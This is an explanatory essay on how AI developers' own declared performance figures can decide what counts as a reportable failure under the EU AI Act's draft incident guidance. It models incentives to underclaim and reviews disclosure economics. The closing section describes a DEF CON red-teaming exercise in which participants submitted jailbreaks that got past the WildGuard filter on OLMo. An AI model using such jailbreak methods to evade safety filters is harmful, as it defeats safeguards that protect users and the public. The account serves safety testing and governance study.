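# Underclaiming AI capabilities when developers' own specifications define failure

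## How a developer's own claims can decide what counts as a failure

In AI governance, underclaiming means stating less about an AI system than its developer's evidence supports. The developer may give a lower performance figure, describe the system vaguely, or name fewer uses than the system can serve. Some incident-reporting rules define failure by the developer's own written statements. Under such a rule, a developer that promises less can break fewer promises, and so may have fewer failures to report. It is unclear how often developers do this, since they also have reason to exaggerate to sell products and attract investors.

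Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to sort arriving patients into urgent and non-urgent. Over three months, the tool sorts 890 of 1,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 89%. The other 110 include a man having a heart attack, whom the tool ranks as low risk. He waits for hours and suffers permanent damage. If the maker declared an accuracy of 92% in its documentation, the tool has failed under a rule that defines failure as missing the declared figure. If the maker declared 85%, the tool has exceeded that figure by four points and hasn't failed under the rule, even though the software and the patient's injury are the same.

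A system's *declared specification* is what its developer states in writing about its performance, purpose and limits. A *trigger rule* is the test for whether an event counts as a reportable incident, a malfunction or a violation. A *malfunction* is a system's failure to work as intended or to reach its stated performance. *Overclaiming* is stating more capability than the evidence supports. A *safety margin* is the gap between the performance a developer expects and the level it declares. A developer can leave one honestly if it explains the gap.

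A trigger rule in US medical device law refers to the maker's specifications. Some schemes for reporting AI flaws compare a model's behaviour with its model card, which describes the model's uses, test results and limits. The main example written for AI is European.

### The Commission's test for a serious incident

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and AI built into certain regulated products. Under Article 73, the "provider", meaning the company that develops such a system or markets it under its own name, must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the amended text, gives the outer deadlines: 15 days after the provider or the user organisation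 becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or for infringements spread across several countries. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and the authority has seven days from the report to take its own measures. These duties give providers practical reasons to care whether an event counts as a serious incident.

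Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that causes one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly. The Act defines neither "incident" nor "malfunctioning". Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), reported broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms. The European Commission tried to fill this gap in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025. The guidance covers only high-risk systems; a separate reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

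An event must first be an incident or a malfunction. Under paragraph 10 of the draft, a system malfunctions when a function is "not performing as intended" or when the system "fails to uphold the performance stated by the provider in the technical documentation". The second criterion makes the provider's own figure part of the legal test. The triage tool therefore malfunctioned over the quarter if its provider declared 92%, but not if it declared 85%.

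The words "as intended" are harder to apply. No maker intends a triage tool to give a heart attack patient low priority, so on a plain reading every missed emergency is a function not performing as intended, whatever the documentation promises. A maker could answer that it intended to build a statistical classifier that would make some errors, that it told hospitals to expect 15 in every 100 patients, and that the tool made 11. On that reading "as intended" refers to the error rate, and the documentation is the obvious evidence of the intended rate, so the declared figure matters again. The draft allows both readings, but the plain one seems stronger because paragraph 10 would otherwise name the same test twice.

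A maker that wins this argument still has to deal with "incident", which is a separate way to meet the definition. The European Commission describes an incident as a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance", and observes that incident definitions elsewhere in EU law generally depend on actual or potential harm. The word "deviation" leaves open what the system deviated from, so a lawyer could argue that the declared specification matters here too. In paragraph 11 the Commission adds that the line between incident and malfunction is not strict, and gives one list of examples for both, which includes misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The list sets no threshold for misclassifications, so a single one, such as that of the man with the heart attack, appears to be enough at this stage.

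"Significant drops in accuracy" are more open to manipulation because the draft doesn't define the starting point for measuring a drop. An authority could use the developer's declared figure or the system's past accuracy. If the tool's accuracy falls from 92% to 89%, it has dropped relative to its past accuracy but is still well within specification if the developer declared 85%.

The event must also have caused the harm, or be likely to have caused it. The Commission's test is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction, and indirect causes count. In one of its examples, which is close to the triage case, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The doctor's part in the harm does not excuse the provider from reporting.

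If a malfunction is defined only by the declared figure, it can be hard to show that the malfunction caused a particular patient's injury. A tool running at exactly 92% would have made 80 errors among the 1,000 patients. This one made 110, so the shortfall accounts for 30 of them, or 27%. If nothing else distinguishes the errors, any given one is more likely than not to be among the 80 that the maker's figure already allowed for. Article 73 accepts a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, and 27% may be enough. The difficulty disappears if the malfunction is the individual misclassification, which plainly did lead to the delay. The declared figure is therefore a poor trigger for single injuries, even when the maker has stated it honestly, and the other routes in the draft would cover most of these cases.

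The harm must be on the Act's list: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Claiming low performance does not change the harm. For example, a recruitment system that screens out women breaches equality law regardless of the accuracy its maker declared for female applicants. The maker could at most argue that the system had not malfunctioned, but the European Commission lists excluding candidates by gender or ethnicity as an example of a reportable infringement.

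Finally, the draft limits causation to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or in a "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it excludes harm from wrong, unexpected use or unexpected user errors. The provider's words matter here too, because the intended purpose is whatever use the provider says the system is for. But Article 3(13) defines foreseeable misuse by how people are likely to behave, so a line in the manual telling nurses not to rely on the ranking gives limited protection if any sensible observer could predict that busy nurses would.

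These steps leave the maker of the triage tool little to gain from declaring 85% in the heart attack case, provided the authority reads "misclassification" literally. The low figure helps more when the harm is spread across many sites. A tool whose performance drops by three points across 200 hospitals may injure dozens of people without any one hospital noticing a suspicious error, so the problem would show only in the overall rate. The low figure also makes it easier to decide against reporting an event, because the provider makes the first judgment about whether it is reportable and can write "within specification" in an internal memo.

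If the triage tool in the example is itself a medical device, Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation has a wider definition of "incident", quoted in a European Commission footnote, which includes any malfunction or deterioration in performance and "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". An understated accuracy figure might itself qualify as inadequate information. Article 73(9) similarly limits reports from providers in Annex III areas that already have equivalent reporting duties, which in the Commission's reading include much of critical infrastructure and finance. The full test in paragraph 10 would apply, for example, to software that ranks emergency calls for dispatch, if it falls outside device law and its provider has no equivalent duty.

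### The OECD's harm-based definition

The Commission says it wants to align with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose AI definitions many governments borrow. But the OECD defines an AI incident differently, as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The draft quotes this definition in a footnote, and the harms it covers are much the same as those in the AI Act. The OECD calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard".

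Malfunction is only one of the three options in the OECD's definition of an AI incident. If someone used the triage tool and that use led to a patient's injury, the event is an AI incident regardless of the 92% and 85% figures. Underclaiming doesn't help the developer under this definition, because the event doesn't have to fall short of a declared level to count.

An OECD-style rule would produce more reports, and more of them would be of little use, because it would cover systems that did exactly what their makers said they would and still hurt someone. A triage tool with an accurately declared accuracy of 92% will misjudge 80 patients in every thousand, and some of them will come to harm. A regulator might want to hear about those cases, or might be overwhelmed by them. The European Commission has the second concern about fundamental rights reports, which it would limit to large-scale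 and significant interference so that authorities do not receive a stream of cases needing no action. A malfunction test also filters out reports, but paragraph 10's wording lets the company being tested help set the standard. Other trigger rules could avoid this weakness without requiring a report of every harm.

### A draft with moving dates

Paragraph 10 is a proposal that the Commission could still reword or drop. Even the final version would only guide compliance with the Act and could not change it. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out on 26 September, with a consultation open until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Later that year the Commission listed the guidance as still in preparation. In a notice reproduced in the European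 Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised the guidance for 2026. In August 2026, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

The start date has moved as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As worded, the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while the incident-reporting duty is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) therefore shows the Act's general start date as unchanged, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a widely used copy of the law, still gives 2 August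 2026 for incident reporting. Latvijas Banka applies the two later dates to the reporting duty. That seems the better reading because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, so the draft is already out of date where it lists machinery among the products subject to Article 73. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant date stays outside the Act unless its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Nobody can yet observe how providers write their documentation when paragraph 10 is in force, so evidence about the incentive has to come from elsewhere.

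### Where the declared figure comes from, and when a low one is honest

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and requires the provider to declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must state what accuracy the provider has tested and what accuracy the hospital or other user can expect. Article 11 requires a technical file, which includes the instructions, before the system goes on sale. None of these articles sets a numerical minimum for a triage tool. The provider chooses the number, and for Annex III uses other than biometrics, it also checks its own compliance without an outside assessor.

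Sales material helps define a system's intended purpose but apparently not its stated performance. Article 3(12) takes the intended purpose from the instructions, "promotional or sales materials and statements", and the technical documentation. A maker that advertises its tool for chest pain therefore cannot easily defend itself by pointing to a technical file that covers only sprains. But paragraph 10 takes the stated performance from the technical documentation alone. If the brochure claims 95% and the file declares 85%, the 85% figure determines whether the system has malfunctioned. The brochure might still be evidence of what the provider intended, and so support a finding that the tool was not performing as intended, but the draft does not say this. As it stands, a company could overstate a product's performance to customers while understating it to its regulator.

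The file does provide some protection against this. Annex IV of the Act, which lists the required contents, requires "the overall expected level of accuracy" in relation to the intended purpose, and the accuracy for the specific groups of people the system will serve. If the maker's tests came out at 92% and it has no reason to expect worse results in hospitals, then the expected level is 92%, and reporting only 85% misstates it. The annex also requires signed and dated test reports, so an authority that opens the file can compare the two numbers.

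A maker may still have good reasons to declare less than the test result. Patients in a rural clinic may differ from those in the test data, and equipment deteriorates with age. Results from small numbers of patients also vary by chance. If a clinic uses a tool with a true accuracy of 92% on 100 patients a quarter, it will record 89% or worse in about 18% of quarters through luck alone. It will record less than 85% in fewer than one quarter in a hundred. A maker could therefore honestly write that it expects 92%, and that a clinic of this size should treat anything below 85% as a sign that something is wrong. The same allowance would be far too generous for a hospital network with 10,000 patients a quarter, where luck would almost never bring a 92% tool down to even 89%.

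A developer whose system scored 92% in testing can honestly state a figure of 85% if the document also reports the 92% and explains the gap, so that readers can judge whether seven points is too much. An underclaiming developer misleads readers by presenting 85% as the expected level and leaving the better result in the test logs.

Paragraph 10 does not reward makers for honestly stating both figures. It refers to "the performance stated by the provider" as if there were only one. If a maker states both, the authority can hold it to the 92%, and the maker may have to argue that the 85% is the one that counts, which it could avoid by stating only the 85%.

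## How far below the truth it pays to claim

A developer that sets its own performance standard wants it low enough to meet but high enough to sell the product. A simple model of that choice gives a rough estimate of how far the standard might fall below the product's true performance. The model covers only the stated-performance test in the Commission's draft, not the separate requirement of harm.

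### The maker's sums

A triage tool's accuracy varies from quarter to quarter. Call a quarter's result X. Its distribution function, F(d), is the probability that X falls below some level d, and its density, f(d), is the rate at which that probability grows as d rises. The maker declares d in its technical documentation. Quarterly sales are worth R(d), which rises with d because hospitals prefer accurate tools. A quarter below d counts as a failure and costs the maker L, which stands for the investigation, the repairs and the bad publicity. The maker's expected payoff per quarter is

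R(d) − L × F(d)

Raising the declared figure by a small amount brings in R′(d) of extra sales per point. It also adds f(d) per point to the chance of failure, and each failure costs L. The maker should keep raising the figure as long as the extra sales are worth more than the extra risk. At the best cautious figure the two are equal:

R′(d) = L × f(d)

In this invented example, the tool's quarterly results follow a bell curve with a mean of 92% and a standard deviation of two points, so about two thirds of quarters land between 90% and 94%. In a hospital with 1,000 patients a quarter, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so most of this spread must come from changes in the patients, the staff or the equipment. Each declared point adds €100,000 in quarterly sales, and each counted failure costs €2 million.

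The two sides balance where f(d) is 100,000 divided by 2,000,000, or 0.05 per point. The bell curve has that height about 3.3 points below its mean, so the maker should declare about 88.7%. It will then fail in about 5% of quarters. The 89% quarter with the heart attack patient, from the opening example, would pass.

Declaring the true mean of 92% would add about €333,000 to sales. But the tool would fail in half of all quarters instead of one in 20, which would add about €904,000 to the expected cost of failures. Claiming less than the true mean is therefore worth about €571,000 a quarter to this maker, and it can do so without lying about any single result.

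Of the two amounts of money, the value of a point and the cost of a failure, only the ratio affects the best declaration, so doubling the penalty to €4 million or halving the value of a point lowers it to about 87.9%. The best declaration also depends on how much the tool's performance varies. If the maker could reduce the standard deviation to one point, it would declare about 90.0%, whereas with a standard deviation of three it would declare 87.8%. Some of the gap between the declared and true figures is therefore an honest safety margin.

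Sales may also jump at a particular declared accuracy. Suppose a large hospital group buys only tools with a declared accuracy of at least 90%. Before counting any sales to that group, declaring 90% instead of 88.7% lowers the maker's payoff by about €88,000 a quarter. If those sales are worth more, the maker will declare exactly 90% and accept a failure in about 16% of quarters. A purchasing rule can therefore undo much of the underclaiming that an incident rule encourages.

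### Weak penalties produce boasting

The equation has another solution, at about 95.3%, but the payoff there is at a low point. Solving the equation is therefore not enough to find the best claim. Above 95.3%, the tool fails nearly every quarter anyway, so each further point of exaggeration brings in €100,000 and adds very little risk. The best cautious figure therefore has to be compared with a claim of 100%, the highest possible.

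| Cost of a counted failure | Best cautious declaration | Chance of failure per quarter | Payoff from the cautious figure | Payoff from declaring 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 89.6% | 12% | €8.84 million | €9.00 million |
| €2 million | 88.7% | 5% | €8.77 million | €8.00 million |
| €4 million | 87.9% | 2% | €8.71 million | €6.00 million |

When a failure costs €1 million, the maker does best by declaring 100% and paying for a failure every quarter. The cautious solution becomes better above about €1.17 million. Below about €500,000, the cautious solution no longer exists, and the payoff rises with the declared figure all the way to 100%.

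The same rule can thus lead makers to overclaim or underclaim, depending on the size of the penalty for failure. If a regulator sees overclaiming everywhere, the penalty may just be too small for the rule to encourage underclaiming. Raising it could lead makers to jump from claiming 100% to claiming something like 89%, without any change in their products.

The calculation should also include the harm requirement, which weakens the penalty. If only one below-standard quarter in ten led to a reportable harm, a €2 million penalty would have an expected cost of €200,000 per below-standard quarter, well inside the range where boasting pays. The proportion may be much higher for a tool that ranks emergency patients, and it could be lower for software that screens job applications, since a small loss of accuracy need not breach anyone's rights.

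The 100% result depends on hospitals continuing to pay for a figure that the tool misses every quarter. Real customers would eventually notice, and some would leave or sue. That would add to the cost of overclaiming, so the switch would come at an official penalty below €1.17 million.

### What the public loses and gains

Suppose an update or a change in the patients lowers the tool's true average from 92% to 90%, so that it misjudges 100 patients in every thousand instead of 80. A declaration of 88.7% would still pass in about 75% of quarters. If the quarters are independent, there is a 31% chance that a whole year goes by without a counted failure. Over that year, the tool would misjudge about 80 more patients than before at a hospital that sees 1,000 a quarter.

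Had the maker declared 92%, the weakened tool would fail in 84% of quarters, so the problem would come up quickly. But the healthy tool would already have been failing in half of them. An authority would therefore learn little from a failure report, which would be only 1.7 times as likely from the weakened tool as from the healthy one. Declaring 88.7% produces fewer reports, but each is better evidence of a problem because it is about five times as likely from the weakened tool.

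An authority with a small staff might reasonably prefer the low figure for that reason, but it needs to know which statistic the figure represents. The tool reaches 88.7% in 95% of quarters, so the figure is almost exactly right as a guarantee with 95% reliability, but 3.3 points too low as the expected accuracy that Annex IV requires. A hospital that reads it as an average may turn down a tool that would have served its patients better than the one it has. If the hospital instead reads it as a floor, with the average printed beside it, it can plan for bad quarters and also notice when results settle at 90%.

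If the maker also printed the average and the authority then held the maker to it, the maker could lose up to €904,000 a quarter. Payment schemes that reward accurate declarations try to change these sums directly.

### Vagueness as a discount on the penalty

So far every shortfall has been provable. A maker can also write its claim so that nobody can say for certain whether the tool has met it. Let s be the chance that an authority can prove a shortfall when one occurs. The payoff becomes

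R(d) − s × L × F(d)

so vague wording works exactly like a smaller penalty. With L at €2 million and s at 80%, the best cautious declaration rises from 88.7% to about 89.0%. A maker that can rely on loose wording has less need of a low number.

Once s falls below about 59%, the effective penalty drops under €1.17 million and the boldest claim becomes the best choice. A document can sound very impressive while committing the maker to nothing that an investigator could test, though the result is slightly odd because vagueness seems to go with modesty. Under an incident rule, the maker has underclaimed because its statements are less precise than its evidence allows, but a customer reading the same page would probably call it a boast.

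Vague claims may also sell a product less well than precise ones, which would lower R. How much lower depends on what buyers infer when a seller won't give a number.

### Do buyers see through it?

The main objection to all this comes from two economists who published almost the same argument in 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they presume the box is empty. The seller does best to print the true number, since buyers assume the worst that the label allows. One of Grossman's examples of a truthful statement is an underclaim, in which a seller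 with a one-ounce diamond says that it weighs at least half an ounce. The seller would lose money by saying this, because buyers would assume that the diamond weighs only half an ounce.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can report or conceal each one but can't falsify any. A buyer who hears that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something and always acts on the most sensible reading of his report, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase.

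Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would rather reveal their grades than be taken for a 2.9. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and the students above that reveal theirs. This continues until the only student with nothing to gain by revealing a grade is the one with a 2.0.

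By this argument, a hospital should read a triage tool's claim of "at least 88.7%" as 88.7% and pay accordingly. The maker of a 92% tool would lose the value of 3.3 points by making that claim, so it should declare 92%.

But the model already counts those 3.3 points as €333,000 in lost sales, which the maker accepts because claiming the points would cost more. Grossman's seller can label a box of seven apples exactly without risk, because the buyer will find seven in it. But an accuracy rate varies, so a maker that declares its average will fall short of it half the time.

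Unravelling can also correct what buyers believe without changing what makers declare. Suppose that all triage tools have the same spread and all makers face the same penalty. Each maker would declare 3.3 points less than its tool's true average, and experienced hospitals would learn to add the 3.3 points back. They would read 88.7% and pay for a 92% tool. Grossman allows for this kind of inference, in which buyers work out the quality because only one type of seller would have made that statement. But the maker's best figure would still be 88.7%, because declaring one more point would still bring in €100,000 and add the same risk. The authority would therefore go on using 88.7% as the test for a malfunction.

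### When disclosure has a price

Grossman warned that the result fails when disclosure is costly. Verrecchia modelled that case in 1983, and Smith presents a simplified version. Each seller must pay a fixed cost to disclose, perhaps because the information helps competitors. Unravelling then stops partway. If revealing a grade cost each student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, everyone below 2.6 would stay silent. The silent students would average 2.3, and a student with 2.6 who paid the 0.3 would also end up at 2.3, so they would gain nothing by revealing it. If the cost were a full grade point or more, even the 4.0 students would stay silent.

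A fixed cost of disclosure can explain why some sellers stay silent, but a moderate cost silences those with weak results, while those with strong results pay it and disclose. Underclaiming requires a maker with good results to hold them back, and a fixed cost causes that only when it is large enough to silence everybody. Smith notes a common criticism of the model, that the cost doesn't depend on how good the news is. Under an incident rule based on declared performance, the cost would rise with the declared figure, because a system is more likely to fall short of a higher one. Research on companies that fear new competitors, which Smith also summarises, may be a better precedent. Good news about demand for a product can attract rivals, and Wagenhofer found in 1990 that a company may disclose only middling results, withholding the best news to keep rivals away.

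Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their company's future earnings. Smith takes from this work the explanation that investors don't know whether a manager has any information to release. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for an uninformed one. In the grades example, suppose that half the students, chosen at random, have no transcript to show. Students who have a transcript but a grade below about 2.83 would then stay silent, and employers would treat any silent student as a 2.83. If employers knew that every student had a transcript, they would treat a silent student as a 2.0.

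This result matters for underclaiming because a maker that has good results but fears the incident rule loses fewer sales by withholding them if hospitals assume it may never have run the test. Suppose the maker has tried its adult triage tool on children and found that it works well. It can leave children out of the documentation, and a hospital can't tell that the results exist.

Smith suggests using the cost explanation where managers clearly have the information and Dye's explanation where outsiders can't tell whether they do. The cost explanation would then apply to the overall accuracy of a high-risk system, because the AI Act requires the provider to test it and everybody knows a figure exists. Dye's explanation would apply to uses the provider never declared, where the law gives outsiders less reason to expect a test result.

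Both explanations still depend on buyers drawing the right conclusions from silence, and many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and could choose whether to show it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough when they saw nothing, at least until they had received repeated feedback on their guesses. The informed players' expectations of how the others would react were accurate on average, and those who expected less suspicion withheld more. A hospital that buys a triage system once in several years gets very little such feedback, so it may not penalise a missing figure at all. If it doesn't, the maker loses almost nothing by leaving the figure out.

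Limited attention can instead favour exaggeration. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a developer with 20 test results and a customer who will read only three would report the best three. The theory permits both exaggeration and underclaiming, so estimating how often AI documents exaggerate requires evidence from the documents themselves.

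Even a suspicious buyer can't check some claims, such as Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. In such cases a seller can offer a warranty against something anyone can observe, such as a car breaking down, and Grossman shows that buyers should treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. A declared accuracy figure looks a bit like a warranty, since the maker suffers if the tool falls short of it. But the hospital receives no payment when that happens, so it has less reason to insist on a high figure than a car buyer has to insist on a full warranty. The maker also chooses what counts as a failure. An incident rule based on harm is closer to the car warranty, because the maker doesn't decide what counts as an injury to a patient.

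Grossman was wary of fixing these problems with a broad legal duty to disclose. Sellers who fear that a buyer will later find an undisclosed fact disclose so many facts, many of them irrelevant, that the disclosures no longer reveal the product's quality. A triage maker under a similar threat could truthfully state its 92% figure deep in a long document, where buyers would be unlikely to find it.

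### The ratchet effect

The model treats every quarter alike, but a maker also has to consider how a good figure will affect the standards it faces later. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed an enterprise whose future targets depend on its current performance. The standard illustration is a Soviet-style factory that beats its plan and receives a harder one the next year. Its manager may therefore accept a smaller bonus now and produce less than the factory could, to keep the next target lower.

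The maker of a triage tool could face the same problem in several ways. Hospitals may object if the maker declares a lower accuracy figure for a new version than for the old one. An authority checking for a "significant drop" in accuracy might use a published run of good results as its baseline. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which might come to mean whatever the best makers have shown to be possible.

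Suppose an update raises the tool's average to 94%, but the maker isn't sure the improvement will last. Raising its declaration from 88.7% to 90.7% would increase its payoff by about €112,000 in each quarter that the average stays at 94%. If the average then falls back to 92% and customers won't accept a lower declaration, the tool will fail in about a quarter of periods, and the maker will be about €211,000 a quarter worse off than if it had left the declaration unchanged. Raising the declaration therefore pays only if the maker expects the improvement to hold for at least roughly two thirds of the quarters ahead. A maker that thinks the odds are even will leave its declaration at 88.7%, even though the tool has improved.

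This loss would disappear if makers could lower a declared figure as easily as they raise it. An authority might allow that when the maker explains the change and shows the supporting test results. The authority would then have to distinguish honest corrections from attempts to lower the figure just before a quarter in which the maker expects to miss it.

A factory manager who fears that high output will lead to higher targets has to produce less, but a software maker can deliver the full 94% and declare a lower figure. The software maker therefore gives up less, and patients are harmed less in the short run. The harm comes later, if the tool slips from 94% to 91% and still comfortably exceeds the declared figure.

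The strength of the effect depends on the alternatives open to the party being judged. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied workers who expect high output to lead their firm to demand more or pay less. In their laboratory experiment, the ratchet effect was substantial without labour market competition, but competition nearly eliminated it, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. Outside the laboratory, targets tend to rise after good results, but not always by enough to leave the manager who delivered them worse off.

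Competition would probably discourage makers of triage tools from underclaiming to customers, since a maker that hides an improvement risks losing sales to one that advertises it. Competition helps less with underclaiming to the authority, because a company that wants to sell to European hospitals has to accept European rules, whereas a worker whose firm keeps raising the quota can look for another employer.

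## Vague wording, narrow scope and lower categories

The maker of a triage tool can promise less without changing its 92% figure. It can word its claims so that nobody can check them, list fewer uses, admit more limits, forbid some uses, stay silent about others, or put the product in a category with lighter duties. These methods weaken different parts of a trigger rule, and some have much greater drawbacks for the maker than others.

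### Promising less without lowering a number

If the maker writes only that the tool "helps nurses set priorities", an investigator can't compare its actual performance with what was declared. Even a precise number can be hard to check. A maker might declare 92% accuracy without explaining whether it compared the tool's rankings with a senior nurse's judgement or with each patient's eventual diagnosis, and after a bad quarter it could pick the more flattering comparison. The AI Act's duty to declare metrics limits this. Besides any lost sales, vague wording deprives the maker of a defence, because a company that never stated an error rate can't show that its errors were within it.

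A maker that lists fewer intended uses can argue that a failure happened outside the tool's purpose. If the maker lists only adult patients and the tool misjudges a child, the maker can blame the hospital for using it on children, even if the tool did well on children in tests. The maker also gives up sales to children's hospitals by leaving children out. Under the Commission's draft, the narrow list gives the maker little protection if the unlisted use is foreseeable, as it would be in an emergency department that treats all ages.

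When a maker lists more known limits, the use still falls within the tool's purpose, but the failure becomes an expected one. If the maker warns that the tool may underrate heart attacks in patients without chest pain, it can argue that missing such a patient was part of the performance it had described. The warning may also be exactly what a nurse needs to know. A blanket statement that the tool can make mistakes with any patient would cover the same error but help nobody. However, the specific warning may put off buyers, and an injured patient's lawyer can use it to show that the maker knew of the danger. A maker that worries mainly about lawsuits therefore has a reason to prefer the blanket statement.

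Prohibiting a use shifts the blame from the maker to whoever ignores the prohibition. For example, the maker might forbid hospitals to act on a ranking before a doctor has checked it. If the software enforces this by waiting for a doctor's confirmation, hospitals lose much of the time they hoped to save, and some won't buy it. A ban that appears only in the terms of use costs the maker almost nothing but gives less protection.

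The effect of leaving a use out of the manual depends on whether the rule treats unlisted uses as permitted or excluded. If the manual doesn't mention children, the maker is still responsible for a misjudged child under a rule that permits unlisted uses, but not under one that excludes them. The disadvantage to the maker is whatever buyers infer from the omission, which may be very little.

Choosing a lower category can exempt a product from the rule, whatever its accuracy, purpose or limits. A maker might present its triage tool as a record-keeping aid that also displays patients in a suggested order. It would then lose what the higher category allows, such as advertising that the tool identifies emergencies. That loss is small if the company can still make stronger claims to customers than it makes to regulators.

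### Flaws that depend on the developer's documents

The main public catalogue of vulnerabilities in ordinary software defines a vulnerability, for every product, as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A company can't change that definition by rewriting its manual. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that AI needs a different approach because people expect AI models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable.

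Coordinated flaw disclosure is a proposal to judge each model against its own model card. It defines a flaw as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the design. Intent means the model's stated purpose, users and expected performance. Scope means the limits of its intended operation, including known problems. The definition is confusing because, under the proposed procedure, the developer rejects reports that are "out-of-scope". In practice, a reportable flaw is behaviour that contradicts the stated intent and that the developer hasn't excluded in its scope statement.

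One sample statement of intent concerns software that detects malicious programs. The vendor promises a false negative rate of 0.1, meaning that the software misses one malicious program in ten, for each customer with more than 100 endpoints, such as laptops and servers. If the software misses 150 of a large customer's 1,000 malicious files, the customer has a flaw to report. If the vendor had promised a rate of 0.2, the customer would have none. A customer with 60 endpoints has no flaw to report at either rate because the promise doesn't cover it. The cut-off is easy to defend, since error rates from small customers would vary a lot by chance, but a vendor could also use a cut-off to exclude most of the small businesses it sells to.

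The main purpose of the scope statement is to exclude known problems that the vendor has "no intent or ability to resolve in the next year". Another example from Cattell and colleagues is packing, which compresses or disguises a program so that a scanner can't easily read it. The vendor lists packing as a known weakness and says it has no plans to deal with it. This is useful to customers, but it means nobody can report the weakness as a flaw. Because "no intent" is enough, a vendor that could fix the problem in a month but would rather spend the money elsewhere gets the same exclusion as one that doesn't know how.

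A vendor that writes very little gets even more protection. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the card for a Mistral model, and call the Mistral card "quite sparse and incomplete for a process such as this". Mistral had released a base model for other developers to train further and build into their own products, and Cattell and colleagues note that this purpose by itself excludes many flaws. The short card therefore isn't evidence that Mistral was avoiding reports, but a vendor that wanted to avoid them could publish a very similar one.

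The vendor also makes the first decision on every report. Cattell and colleagues propose letting reporters appeal to an independent panel and treating widely adopted uses as in scope even if the vendor never listed them.

### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, the organisers of Generative Red Team 2 tried the scheme at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a model that filters harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports over two days. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

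The organisers wanted people to find flaws, so they taunted the hackers by saying they would fail and deliberately filled the model card with claims that OLMo couldn't meet. They claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and they set out in detail what WildGuard should do. The vast majority of reports concerned the filtering of harmful content. This was partly because hackers like getting past filters, but the detailed claims about WildGuard also gave them more to test.

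Each report had to show that a problem was important, that evidence supported it and that it contradicted the documentation. Most failed the importance check, often because they gave one example of a known kind of failure and showed no systematic pattern. To keep participants engaged, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards by hiding a harmful purpose, and the panel stopped paying $50 for those at the end of the first day. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to demonstrate broader failures and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

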